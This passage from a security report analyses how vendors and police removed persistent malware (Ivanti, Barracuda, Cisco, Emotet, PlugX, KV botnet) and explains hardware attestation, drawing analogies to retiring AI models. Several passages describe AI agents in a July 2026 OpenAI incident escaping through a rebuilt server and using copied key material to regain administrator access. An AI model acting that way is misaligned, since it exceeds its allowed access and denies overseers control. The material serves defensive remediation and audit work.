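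Both versions of the tool failed in real cases. CISA published *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* with the FBI and agencies from four other countries on 29 February 2024. It reports that investigators found web shells (small programs that let an outsider run commands through a web server) on devices where the tool had found no mismatched files. On some devices the intruders had also overwritten files and returned the system to a "clean state". CISA warned that a passed check could create a false sense of security.

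A web shell that the tool misses is still on the device, and a better tool might find it. If the intruders have removed their traces, the tool may correctly report that the files are clean, but the owner can wrongly conclude that nobody broke in and so see no reason to replace the passwords the intruders copied.

Ivanti said in its defence that the tool gives a snapshot and that it had always told owners to combine it with other monitoring. That is fair, although owners of a sealed device have few other ways to look inside. On 27 February Ivanti released a better version of the external tool, which gives owners a readable copy of any new or changed files, where previously Ivanti's support staff had to decrypt it for them. CISA recommended running the new version despite its doubts about the old one.

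### The dispute over factory resets

A factory reset is supposed to return a device to the condition it was in when it left the manufacturer. CISA tested this in a closed laboratory network on a virtual version of the Ivanti appliance, which runs as software on an ordinary server. Its researchers broke in using the known flaws and kept full control through factory resets and upgrades. The integrity checkers detected nothing, creating what CISA called "the illusion of a clean installation".

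The code that preserved the intruders' access was on an encrypted part of the drive. To find it, an administrator would have had to decrypt that part and compare it with a clean installation, which CISA said was not easy. The agency concluded that it was safest to assume a sophisticated intruder could keep access through a reset and then lie dormant for any length of time.

Ivanti replied that neither it, CISA nor the incident-response firm Mandiant had seen this happen to a customer. It believed an intruder who tried it remotely would lose the connection to the device. It considered customers not at risk if they had patched and successfully reset a physical device, or installed a new virtual one. But it told customers with virtual devices to install a new copy instead of resetting the old one, because those resets "have not been consistently successful".

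Two days before CISA's advisory, Mandiant published *Cutting Edge, Part 3* (Lin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which describes malware that a suspected Chinese espionage group had designed to persist through upgrades, patches and factory resets. The attempts to survive a reset failed because the malware didn't account for a mismatch between two encryption keys. Mandiant and Ivanti examined one affected device after its reset and found no trace of the malware. The keys differed because that device had received at least one update since its installation, so the result is weak evidence about devices that had never been updated.

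The evidence favours Ivanti on whether any intruder had survived a reset by then, since three organisations had been investigating and none knew of a case. But they could only know of cases on devices that somebody had examined properly, and most owners were relying on a checker that CISA had found unreliable. Mandiant's report describes a forensic examination of one device after a reset.

CISA has the better argument on whether an owner can rely on a reset to rule out an intruder. The real malware failed because its makers overlooked something, and nothing in the reset process detected it. Ivanti could well be right about the lost connection, but it did not provide the test results an outsider would need to check its claim.

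CISA's experiment covered only one version of a virtual appliance, so it doesn't prove that the same thing would work on Ivanti's hardware. The physical devices do have a related weakness: they restore themselves from a factory copy on a separate part of their own storage, which an intruder with full control of the device may be able to reach. CISA therefore advised organisations choosing a new product to look for one they can restore from trusted outside media. If a device's own software can alter the tool that validates it, CISA said, the only way to establish a root of trust is to send the device back to the manufacturer.

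According to Ivanti, CISA instructed federal agencies to take each device out of service, look for signs of further intrusion, reset and patch it, and then put it back into use. Ivanti complained that many news reports had covered only the first step. CISA urged all organisations to consider the risk of persistent access when deciding whether to keep the devices, but it did not tell everyone to discard them. It seems to have regarded a reset as good enough for resuming service, which is a lower standard than proving to a sceptical outsider that an intruder has gone.

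### RESURGE: malware that waits

In January 2025 Mandiant identified a group exploiting another flaw in Connect Secure. On 28 March CISA (2025) described RESURGE, malware associated with that flaw. RESURGE survives reboots, interferes with the device's integrity checks, and can copy a web shell to the boot disk.

CISA still recommended a factory reset "for the highest level of confidence". This is a little surprising after its experiment the year before, but a reset was probably the strongest remedy most owners could carry out themselves. For virtual and cloud devices, CISA specified a reset from an external image known to be clean, which avoids the main weakness of an ordinary reset because the intruder never had access to that image.

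The agency also wanted owners to change the passwords of all domain users and local accounts. One account, krbtgt, needs its password changed twice. Windows networks use this account to encrypt and sign the tickets that prove who a user is. It keeps its last two passwords, so a stolen one may still work after a single change. Even if the owner cleaned the device perfectly, the intruder could then still make valid tickets, much as OpenAI's agents could make new tokens with a stolen signing key.

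CISA updated its findings on the RESURGE malware on 26 February 2026, according to AHA's *CISA report updates findings on RESURGE malware attacks* (2026). RESURGE can remain inactive until its operator connects to the device, so routine scans and monitoring may miss it. HSToday's *CISA Issues Updated RESURGE Malware Analysis Highlighting a Stealthy but Active Threat* reports CISA's warning that the malware might still be on Ivanti devices, undetected.

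The analysis was based on three files from one critical infrastructure provider's device, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One of the other files was malware that tampers with the device's logs. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told the publication that defenders "might believe they've remediated the issue" while the implant remained, and might not find out because they couldn't trust the logs.

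The update gives owners who only patched in early 2025 less reason to believe their devices are clean, because a year without signs of infection is little evidence that the malware is gone, as was the case with CosmicStrand. The warning doesn't mean that RESURGE survives a proper factory reset, and files from one device can't show how many others are infected.

### Barracuda: from patching to replacement in eleven days

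Barracuda's Email Security Gateway screens incoming email. On 19 May 2023, Barracuda identified a flaw in it that intruders had been exploiting since at least October 2022 (Barracuda, 2023). The company patched every device worldwide the next day and sent out a second patch on 21 May to contain the intruders. Customers didn't have to install either patch themselves.

The intruders responded almost at once by changing their malware and adding new ways to stay on the devices. Between 22 and 24 May, they intensively targeted victims in at least 16 countries. Mandiant, which Barracuda had hired to help investigate, attributes the campaign to a group spying for China (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023, *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability*).

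Barracuda first advised customers on 31 May to replace compromised devices, according to a company statement published by OODA Loop. On 6 June it repeated the advice more strongly, telling them to replace the devices "regardless of patch version level" (Krebs on Security, 2023). Two days later it said that about 5% of active devices had shown signs of compromise. It acknowledged in CRN's *Barracuda Says Attacks On Compromised Email Security Customers Are ‘Ongoing’* that malware was still active on some of these despite additional patches. It offered the replacements free of charge.

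The security company Rapid7 (2023) called the change of advice "fairly stunning" and took it to imply that the malware could survive a wipe. Mandiant's Austin Larsen gave a different reason in TechTarget's *Chinese nation state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*. He said Barracuda could have reimaged the devices from their recovery partitions, but chose to replace them out of caution because the intruders were skilled and the company could not see fully into every compromised device. A vendor may order replacement because it doesn't know where the malware is, so the order alone doesn't prove that there is a firmware implant.

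### Intruders who expected the clean-up

Mandiant's second report, published in late August, described another surge of activity in early June, the most intense of the campaign, as the intruders tried to keep access to their most valued targets. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack*, they had put a backdoor called SkipJack on about 5.8% of the compromised devices and one called DepthCharge on about 2.64%, and had created their own user accounts on roughly 5%.

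Cybersecurity Dive reported that DepthCharge first appeared on 30 May, within about a day of the first replacement advice. Mandiant concluded that the group had anticipated the clean-up and had tools ready for it. The intruders meant DepthCharge to infect the replacement devices that customers installed. Anything copied from the old device, such as a backup of its settings, could carry an infection to the new one. To avoid this, an owner has to set up the new device from scratch or from settings saved before the break-in, which in this case could mean before October 2022.

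At most 8.4% of compromised devices had SkipJack or DepthCharge. Since about 5% of all devices were compromised, that is at most roughly 0.4% of the total. Most customers who replaced a device would have been free of both backdoors without replacing it, but they had no dependable way of knowing this. The figures also count only what Mandiant found.

The intruders were also selective, which the averages don't show. They deployed SkipJack mainly at government and technology organisations, and another new backdoor only at government or government-related ones.

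### Were the patches ineffective?

On 23 August the FBI advised customers to remove every Email Security Gateway immediately. The FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) calls the patches "ineffective" and says the bureau was still seeing active intrusions. Barracuda's security chief, Riaz Lakhani, told Cybersecurity Dive that the first patch had fully fixed the flaw. Mandiant and Barracuda knew of no device newly compromised through it since 20 May.

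Much of this disagreement comes from what each side expected a patch to do. A patch can close the flaw completely and still leave an intruder on a device that was already compromised. The active intrusions the FBI saw are consistent with that. But the FBI also said it considered all affected devices still vulnerable to the exploit, which contradicts Mandiant. Mandiant's account is better supported on this point, even though Barracuda had hired the firm. Barracuda had given Mandiant data from its entire fleet, while the FBI's notice describes no break-in through the flaw on a patched device.

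Barracuda and the FBI agreed that compromised devices had to be removed, but Barracuda, unlike the FBI, thought customers could keep the rest. Barracuda displayed a notice in the interface of each device that showed signs of compromise, and told other customers they had no reason to worry. The FBI warned that the intruders had often covered their tracks, so a scan of the device alone might miss the intrusion. It told customers to search their network logs for connections to addresses the intruders used. This is good advice for any suspect device, because an intruder who controls only that device can't alter records kept elsewhere.

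Replacing every device would have meant replacing about 20 times as many as Barracuda proposed, which was probably excessive for most small businesses. Government offices were far more likely to be targets, so they had good reason to follow the FBI's advice.

Neither policy would have removed an intruder from the rest of a customer's network. The group had used some of the devices to get into victims' other systems, and Barracuda said its investigation did not cover customers' own environments. The FBI told customers to replace all credentials and certificates that had been on a compromised device. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) also warns customers who had managed the device with privileged accounts from their wider network. Barracuda had marked the incident "resolved for most customers" on 3 August, nearly three weeks before the FBI's notice.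 A vendor can reasonably close its own case at that stage, but the "resolved" status was not evidence that any particular customer's network was clean.

### Cisco: models with and without secure boot

In September 2025 Cisco reported a campaign against its ASA 5500-X firewalls. The intruders had altered the firmware that starts the device on some of them, so their access survived reboots and software upgrades. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an analysis of the implant, which it named RayInitiator. As with LoJax, replacing all the software above the implant would not remove it.

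Cisco had found altered firmware only on older models that lacked hardware-anchored secure boot. With this feature, a component that software updates can't rewrite starts a chain of signature checks each time the device is switched on. Cisco said it had seen no successful compromise and no implant on models that had it. CISA ordered US federal agencies to check their devices for signs of intrusion and to permanently disconnect any model whose support ended by 30 September 2025. The NCSC also urged owners to replace models that were out of support.

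The findings on the older models establish that a reboot and an upgrade are not enough to clean a firewall whose boot firmware nobody checks. Secure boot plausibly protected the newer models, since it is designed to block altered boot firmware, but this is less certain.

The comparison can't establish that, however, because Cisco had seen no successful break-ins on the newer models. If intruders got into 50 old firewalls and altered the firmware on 20 of them, the persistence rate for old models would be 40%. But if they got into no new firewalls, there would be no rate to compare it with, because secure boot would never have been tested against an implant. A valid test needs devices of both kinds that intruders had already entered.

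Other differences between the models could explain the pattern. The compromised firewalls ran older software and were at or near the end of support. Their owners may have maintained them less carefully. Or the intruders may have avoided newer models because they knew an implant wouldn't last, in which case secure boot did help by deterring them. Investigators who had learned to recognise one kind of altered firmware might also have overlooked a different method on newer hardware.

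Even if secure boot works perfectly, it covers only the software it checks at start-up. It doesn't stop someone from breaking into a running firewall and copying its passwords, and it may not cover settings or other data that the approved software reads later. Secure boot can be a good reason to choose one model over another, but it doesn't prove that a particular firewall is clean.

On the older models, Cisco's fixed software also checked the boot firmware for the implant and removed it if found. Cisco still advised owners of compromised devices to treat the whole configuration as untrusted and replace the passwords, certificates and keys. In November 2025 CISA reported that federal agencies had listed some devices as patched when they were running versions that were still vulnerable. Anyone auditing a clean-up should therefore check the exact version on each device rather than rely on a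 report that it was patched.

### Ranking the remedies

The table lists the measures in order of how much they rule out, from least to most, assuming each works as intended.

| Measure | What it rules out | What may remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | New break-ins through the same flaw | An intruder who is already inside | Low: a short interruption |
| Integrity check | Changes to the files it compares, if nobody has deceived the checker | Malware in files it skips, and access through stolen passwords | Low: staff time, and more if it finds something |
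| Factory reset | Malware in the working software | Code in the device's own recovery copy or firmware | Moderate: downtime and a new set-up |
| Rebuild from an outside image | Malware in any software that the image overwrites | Firmware implants | Moderate if the vendor supplies an image, otherwise impossible |
| Replacement | Everything on the old device | Infected settings copied to the new one, and intruders elsewhere | High: new hardware, delivery and set-up |

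Unlike the others, an integrity check removes nothing. It ranks above a patch because it is designed to detect an intruder, but, as with iLOBleed's update reports, a bad result is much stronger evidence of compromise than a good result is of a clean device. The check is most useful for deciding which devices to reset or replace first.

For a virtual appliance, a rebuild from an outside image is clearly better than a reset, because it takes a similar amount of work and doesn't depend on anything the intruder could have altered. Ivanti came to recommend rebuilds too, but because resets kept failing. Hugging Face could rebuild suspect servers freely in July 2026 because it ran them from its own stored images. The owner of a sealed physical appliance can often only reset or replace it.

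Whether to reset or replace an appliance should depend on who may have controlled it. If an operator is retiring an old model and has no sign of an intrusion, patching and resetting its appliances is a sensible precaution, and buying new ones would be wasteful. If a capable intruder or a similarly skilled AI agent has controlled an appliance, replacing it is worth the money. A new firewall costs very little compared with a frontier model, and the operator won't have to convince a sceptical auditor that a reset was enough.

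An operator who changes passwords before cleaning a login gateway may give the new ones to whoever controls it. The safer order is to disconnect the device, clean or replace it, patch it, and only then issue new credentials. The FBI also asked Barracuda customers to copy a compromised device's storage for forensic analysis. An operator should do this before returning the device, since the copy may be the only record of which passwords and certificates were on the device.

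## Emotet, PlugX and the KV botnet: infections that came back

A botnet is a network of hacked computers that someone controls remotely. Police can't replace these computers the way an organisation can replace a firewall it distrusts, because the machines belong to thousands of people, most of whom don't know about the infection, and nobody has a complete list of them. Police have still removed malware from several botnets, mostly by sending commands through the malware's own control channel. Emotet later came back, and the people removing PlugX and the KV botnet's malware warned that reinfection was possible.

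### Emotet's ten months away

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware that stole banking details. Its operators later used infected email attachments to break into computers around the world and sold the access to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its network of several hundred servers, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

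The infected computers regularly fetched updates from the servers, so the police could use the servers to reach them. Police outside the US replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written, and the computers downloaded it at their next update. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, this file stopped Emotet's operators from communicating with the computers but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

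Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, contained Emotet before removing it. The agency wanted time to identify the affected systems and collect evidence, according to its statement quoted in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The malware was uninstalled on 25 April.

Malwarebytes, a security company quoted by SearchSecurity, found that the uninstaller deleted the service and the Windows setting that started Emotet, tried and failed to move the malware's file, and then quit. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a notice from a security group for water utilities, warned that other files and other malware would remain. Emotet's program may therefore have stayed on many disks with nothing left to start it, which is closer to stopping a system than to destroying it.

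The number of computers the uninstaller reached is also unclear. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the US. WaterISAC estimated that roughly one million infections remained in April 2021. The BKA said that month that it had redirected the malware on "more than 50,000 IT systems" to police servers. The 1.6 million covers nine and a half months, and owners could have cleaned or discarded many of those machines by April 2021. That doesn't explain the twentyfold gap between WaterISAC's figure and the BKA's. One of them may cover only part of the botnet, but neither source explains what it counted.

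In mid-November, a security researcher noticed that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers it already controlled. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that Emotet's operators had set up new control servers. Cryptolaemus, a volunteer group that had helped the police, thought the new botnet was still small, but it grew quickly. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point found that Emotet's activity had reached at least half its January 2021 level, and it was still rising in December.

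### What the police had not removed

The mass uninstallation probably worked. The computers infected in November got a new version of Emotet from a different botnet, so its return didn't depend on copies the uninstaller had missed. Emotet came back because the people behind it, its source code and its partner networks had survived.

Ukrainian police raided a home and identified two participants, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021), but enough of the group remained free to rebuild. In January, John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, had warned CyberScoop reporter Lyngaas that success often depends on detaining the main people for a longer period as well as seizing their servers. Even arrests don't always keep malware from returning. Ladutska and colleagues describe TrickBot as the successor to Dyre, malware whose operators the Russian authorities had arrested. TrickBot appeared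 in 2016 with much of Dyre's code.

Seizing servers doesn't remove source code if a developer has another copy. The version of Emotet that appeared in November used different encryption and was harder to analyse, so someone evidently still had the code and knew how to change it. The police could not have ruled this out in January by examining the servers, however carefully.

TrickBot was Emotet's most important partner, and it had already survived a takedown. In October 2020 a group of companies disabled 94% of its core servers, but Check Point still ranked it the most widespread malware in three months of 2021 and counted more than 140,000 victims since the takedown. Emotet had spread TrickBot in earlier years, and the police file left such malware in place. Some of the computers that TrickBot infected with Emotet in November may therefore have caught TrickBot from Emotet before January,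 although neither The Record nor Check Point gives a number.

Demand from paying customers was also a reason to rebuild Emotet. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* reports that researchers at the company AdvIntel believe the operators of Conti, a ransomware group, greatly influenced its return.

The operation was still useful, because it kept Emotet away for almost ten months and infections were expensive to clean up. One North Carolina school district lost more than $1.4 million to an infection in 2017. But even if a check of every previously infected computer in May 2021 had found no working copy of Emotet, it would have been a poor way to predict whether Emotet would return by November.

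### Counting PlugX

PlugX is a family of remote-control malware that is more than 15 years old. The US government says China paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop one version of it. That version copies itself onto USB drives, and it spread far beyond its intended targets.

In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address that this version contacts for instructions. According to The Record, the address cost $7. Sekoia expected a few thousand victims, but 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses contacted its server every day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months. The malware was almost four years old by then, and its operators had lost control of it.

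In *Unplugging PlugX*, Sekoia's account of the work, Aimé and Meslay (2024) say that the botnet could be considered dead, but that anyone who owned the address or could intercept traffic to it could send the infected computers any command. The computers were therefore still dangerous without their original operators, and for a time anyone could have bought control of them for $7.

The figures are counts of internet addresses, so the number of computers could be much lower or higher. Internet providers often change a home connection's address, so one computer can be counted many times. If the same 95,000 computers made all the contacts and never shared an address, each would have needed about 26 addresses to produce 2.5 million in six months, or a new one every week. That is plausible for many home connections, so the larger figure could be almost entirely repeats. But all the computers in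 an office may share one address, so even the daily figure may be too low. The daily count also leaves out any computer that was switched off that day.

The count was also limited to computers that contacted Sekoia's own address. Aimé and Meslay list four known control servers for the worm's few variants, and the count would not have included any computer whose variant contacted one of the others.

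The same difficulty affects the American figures. The FBI saw at least 45,000 US addresses contact the control server from September 2023 onwards, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*. It deleted PlugX from about 4,258 "computers and networks", less than a tenth as many. Changing addresses could account for most of the gap, and some owners will have cleaned or replaced their computers before the deletions began in August 2024. But the figures don't rule out that the FBI missed many machines. The unit "computers and networks" also makes the comparison harder, because one network can contain many computers.

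### Drives in drawers

PlugX had a command that made it delete itself. Sekoia found and reported the command, and French police led an international operation to use it. Security Affairs reports that the French authorities passed the method to partner countries through Europol. Before using the command in the US, the FBI tested it and confirmed that it removed the malware without disturbing anything else on the computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

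A remote command can only reach a computer that is running and connected. The worm's makers designed it to cross into networks with no internet connection by copying itself to a USB drive that someone then carries inside. Computers on those networks never contact the control server, so they don't show up in the count and can't receive the command. The command also can't reach an infected USB drive in a drawer, because nothing on the drive runs until somebody plugs it in. The drive can then infect a computer that the police have already cleaned.

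Sekoia had considered a more thorough method, which would send infected computers a program to clean any attached USB drives as well. According to an article reposted on cur.at, the company warned that neither method would reach isolated networks or unplugged drives. The more thorough method is also riskier, because it deletes files from a drive that may belong to somebody else and hold things its owner needs. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention USB drives, but it recommends antivirus software and security updates to help prevent reinfection.

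The announcement describes the tests before the operation but not any check afterwards that a particular computer was clean. The obvious check is whether the computer stops contacting the control server. This is decent evidence when thousands of machines stop at once, because that wouldn't happen by chance. It is much weaker evidence for a single machine, since the owner may have switched it off.

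### Permission to delete

Sending a delete command to a stranger's computer changes it without the owner's consent, which is ordinarily illegal even if the owner benefits. Sekoia therefore did not send the command on its own initiative. It offered national authorities the information they needed for what it called "sovereign disinfection", in which each country would decide whether to disinfect the computers on its own territory.

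In the US this required warrants, and the Justice Department obtained nine from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024. The government kept the operation secret until January 2025, according to The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers*, and the FBI then notified owners through their internet providers. The American part of the operation ended because the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, so the end date is little evidence of how many infections were left. A laptop that stayed switched off from August to January would have missed the whole operation.

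Emotet was more awkward because police in one country were changing software on computers in many others. In its affidavit, the FBI was careful to state that foreign agents had replaced the malware on the overseas servers. According to WaterISAC, it wasn't clear in April whether the German uninstaller also covered computers in the US. That month, the FBI itself acted without owners' consent when it deleted hundreds of web shells from Microsoft Exchange email servers.

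Germany has since written such powers into law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), the government's bill of 22 June, would let the BKA and the Federal Police redirect or block traffic, and read, delete or alter data connected with an attack, without the knowledge of the people affected. For the Federal Police, the bill sets these conditions:

- If an intervention in somebody's private system could collect data without their consent, the police need a court order and an urgent danger to something important, such as the security of the state or the computers of a large number of people.
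- In an emergency, senior officials can give the order themselves, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.
- The police must limit the deletion to data connected with the attack as far as they technically can, and reverse their other changes afterwards if that is possible and doesn't defeat the purpose.

The Bundestag approved the new powers in November, according to *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026), and dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reported that the upper house, the Bundesrat, had followed by 20 November. The detectives' association BDK (2026) had welcomed an earlier draft as the first to give federal authorities explicit powers to stop cyberattacks preventively. The industry association Bitkom objected that the powers amount to hacking back, and that the police could hit uninvolved people if attackers leave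 false trails. That objection is strong for counterattacks on a suspected attacker's server, but weaker for an operation like the one against PlugX, where police can identify an infected computer because it contacts a known address.

Besides malware, the bill's definition of attack data includes data that an attack targeted, especially data it moved to another system. On a plain reading, this could cover stolen model weights on a server in Germany, although acting on a copy in another country would require that country's cooperation.

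### The KV botnet: clean but still vulnerable

In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the KV botnet's malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers and blocked them from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet. Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had been using the routers to disguise where its attacks on critical infrastructure came from.

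The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, published in January 2024, describes the limits of this cleanup. Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models too old to receive security updates, so the weakness that let the hackers in was still there. Restarting a router also removed the FBI's protection against reinfection. The department warned that the cleaned routers "remain vulnerable to future exploitation by Volt Typhoon and other hackers" and urged owners to replace them.

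Many people restart their router as soon as their internet connection fails, so much of the protection probably disappeared within months without anyone intending it. The owners would have had no sign of the change. The FBI did notify them, but it was up to them whether to buy a new router.

The announcement came about a month after the operation and doesn't include the number of routers that were reinfected. A count that early would have been misleading anyway, because if 5% of the routers still clean were reinfected each month, 95% would be clean after one month, but nearly half would have been reinfected after a year. To show that such a removal has lasted, somebody has to repeat the count much later and also count how many owners have replaced their routers.

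An operator who is still active can also try to stop the removal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* reports that Flax Typhoon, another group working for the Chinese state, tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting its botnet of more than 200,000 devices. PlugX was easier to remove in this respect because its operators no longer controlled the server.

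### Four causes of return

Unwanted software can return because the clean-up missed a copy, left a weakness unfixed, left stolen credentials working, or left someone able to start again. These causes can overlap, but each needs its own remedy and has a counterpart in AI systems.

| Cause of return | Botnet example | Remedy | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed copy | PlugX on USB drives and offline computers | Find and destroy each copy | A forgotten checkpoint, or weights that have leaked |
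| Unrepaired weakness | Old routers in the KV botnet | Repair or replace the device | A sandbox that agents can still escape from |
| Surviving credentials | Passwords that Emotet stole | Replace every password and key | Keys that an agent has copied |
| Operator able to start again | Emotet's developers and their partners | Arrest the people, or take away what they need to rebuild | A developer who can retrain the model |

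OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is direct evidence for the first three counterparts: the overlooked checkpoint, the rebuilt server that agents escaped through again, and the leftover key material that let other agents regain administrator access.

This is better evidence about credentials than the Emotet case. Dutch police found a database of email addresses, usernames and passwords that Emotet had stolen, and set up a website where people could check whether theirs were in it. Those passwords still worked after the malware was uninstalled, until their owners changed them. But Emotet reportedly returned through TrickBot, and nothing in the reports suggests that its operators needed the old passwords.

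Unlike PlugX, a missed copy of a model doesn't spread by itself. One infected USB drive can start a new outbreak when somebody plugs it in, whereas a forgotten checkpoint stays where it is until a person or an agent loads it onto suitable hardware. The checkpoint is therefore less urgent to find, but no easier, and its weights can be far more valuable than a copy of PlugX to whoever has them.

The analogy to Emotet's developers is less exact. A company that destroys a model's weights usually still has the training code, data and staff, so it could train a very similar model. Few organisations have enough hardware to do this for a frontier model, and they are much easier to watch than a criminal gang. Arrests are also less relevant if AI agents acted without anyone directing them.

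When something comes back, its form can help identify the cause. The Emotet of November 2021 was a new version with new servers, which suggested that its developers had brought it back. The PlugX computers were still contacting an address that their operators had abandoned, which suggested that nobody had removed the old copies. If investigators found a supposedly deleted AI model running, they could compare a digest of its weights with those of the old checkpoints, provided the developer had kept a record of them. A match would show that a copy had survived, but a mismatch would not rule that out, because fine-tuning an old copy also changes the file.

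## Attestation and hardware roots of trust: how they work and where they have failed

Police who removed malware from botnets could judge the infected computers only from outside, mostly by whether they had stopped contacting a server. An operator that retires an AI model controls its own machines, so it can give an auditor an attestation from each one. An ordinary status message is easy to fake, as iLOBleed showed, so attestation relies on a part of the machine that its other software can't control.

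Suppose an operator has retired a model that ran on a server with eight graphics processors. The operator has rebuilt the server and says it now runs only approved software, but an outside auditor wants evidence.

### Measuring each stage before it runs

A server starts in stages. Fixed code inside a chip starts the boot firmware, which starts a small program called the boot loader, which starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage computes a digest, called a measurement, of the next stage before handing over control.

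The measurements go into a protected register. Software can't set this register to a value of its choice and can only ask for an update, which follows a fixed formula:

new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

The hash function computes digests. The register returns to a known starting value when the server restarts, and its final value depends on every measurement since then and on their order.

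Real registers use a hash function such as SHA-256, but suppose a simpler one multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The approved boot firmware has the measurement 412, the boot loader 305 and the kernel 778. The table compares a normal start with one in which somebody has altered the boot loader, changing its measurement to 306.

| After measuring | Approved software | Altered boot loader |
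|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 000 | 000 |
| Boot firmware | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 189 | 190 |
| Kernel | 101 | 108 |

An auditor who expects 101 and receives 108 knows that something has changed. To find out what, the auditor needs the server's log of individual measurements. If repeating the calculation from the log gives the value in the register, the log matches what the register received, and the auditor can see that the boot loader's entry is wrong.

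The altered boot loader can't remove its own measurement, because the boot firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. But it controls what goes into the register next. With the toy function, it could report 771 as the kernel's measurement instead of 778, and the final value would be 101 again. SHA-256 prevents this because no publicly known method can find an input that gives a chosen output in fewer than about 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

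All of this depends on the fixed code at the start. If that code were malicious, it could record the approved measurement of the boot firmware but load different firmware, and every later value would look right. The fixed code is a root of trust because nothing runs before it that could measure it.

Secure boot blocks software without a valid signature, whereas measured boot lets any software run and records it. Secure boot is better at stopping an intruder's code, but measured boot is more useful to an outsider, who can compare the record with a list of expected software.

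### Who signs and who checks

To get a report, the auditor sends the server a fresh random number, called a challenge. A protected chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The auditor checks the signature and the number, then compares the value with the expected one. The challenge prevents the operator from replaying a report saved when the value would have matched.

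Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the standard names for the parties involved. Their document is also known as RFC 9334, its number in the series that sets out how the internet works. In the example:

- The server is the attester, which produces the evidence.
- The verifier appraises that evidence. This could be the auditor or a specialised service.
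- The auditor is the relying party, who decides what to do with the result.
- The chip's manufacturer is the endorser, who vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
- The makers of the firmware and software are reference value providers, who publish the measurements of approved versions.

One organisation can have several of these roles, which is convenient inside a company but bad for an audit. If the operator supplies the reference values for its own software, it can approve any software it chooses. The auditor would have to examine that software and compute the values independently, but a developer may not want to show it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes using protected environments to build and examine the developer's private software and certify the result without disclosing the software.

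Evidence can reach a verifier by different routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a result and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the auditor receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. A sceptical auditor should prefer the background-check model, because the server may keep a result from the passport model and present it after its software has changed.

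### Reports from inside the server

Attestation also has to cover the firmware in the server's other components, such as its graphics processors, drives and management controller. Several technologies each do part of the job:

- The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores the registers and signs their values. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself, so another component has to supply them.
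- DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, gives small components an identity without a TPM. It combines a secret unique to the device with the measurement of its first code to produce the device's keys, so altered code ends up with different keys.
- SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is a common format in which the server can ask each component for its certificates and signed measurements.
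- Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into processors for data centres.
- Nvidia's accelerator attestation has each graphics processor sign measurements of its own firmware and settings, which a verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia.

One component has to combine these reports. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large network router with many slots. Each slot produces its own evidence, but only a main slot can communicate with the verifier. The main slot gathers the evidence from the others and adds a description of how the device fits together. In the AI server, a component in the same role would forward the reports of the eight graphics processors.

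The auditor then depends on that component for the list of parts. If the server contains an additional drive that doesn't support attestation, valid reports from eight processors won't reveal it. Purchase records or a look inside the case can reveal the drive, so the auditor still needs an inventory.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves only that someone with access to a particular key signed particular values after receiving the challenge. To conclude that a particular machine had loaded the measured parts at that time, the auditor has to assume that the key exists only in that machine's chip, that the root of trust measures and reports accurately, and that nobody can forge the signature. These assumptions are reasonable in many settings, but even when they hold, the report leaves several things unverified.

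The measurements usually cover only the code that the server started, so weights lying unused on its drive wouldn't change the final value.

Approved software can also have flaws. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the protections in AMD's server processors, says, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." The package server that OpenAI rebuilt on 6 July might well have passed attestation while agents were escaping through it.

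Attestation can also miss changes made after start-up. If an intruder alters a program that is already running, the register keeps its old value. The operator could also pass the check and restart the server with different software minutes later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) suggests several ways to show that approved firmware is present continuously. One is to send challenges at random times and require a quick answer. Another is a hardware counter that records any period in which the chip ran without properly signed firmware.

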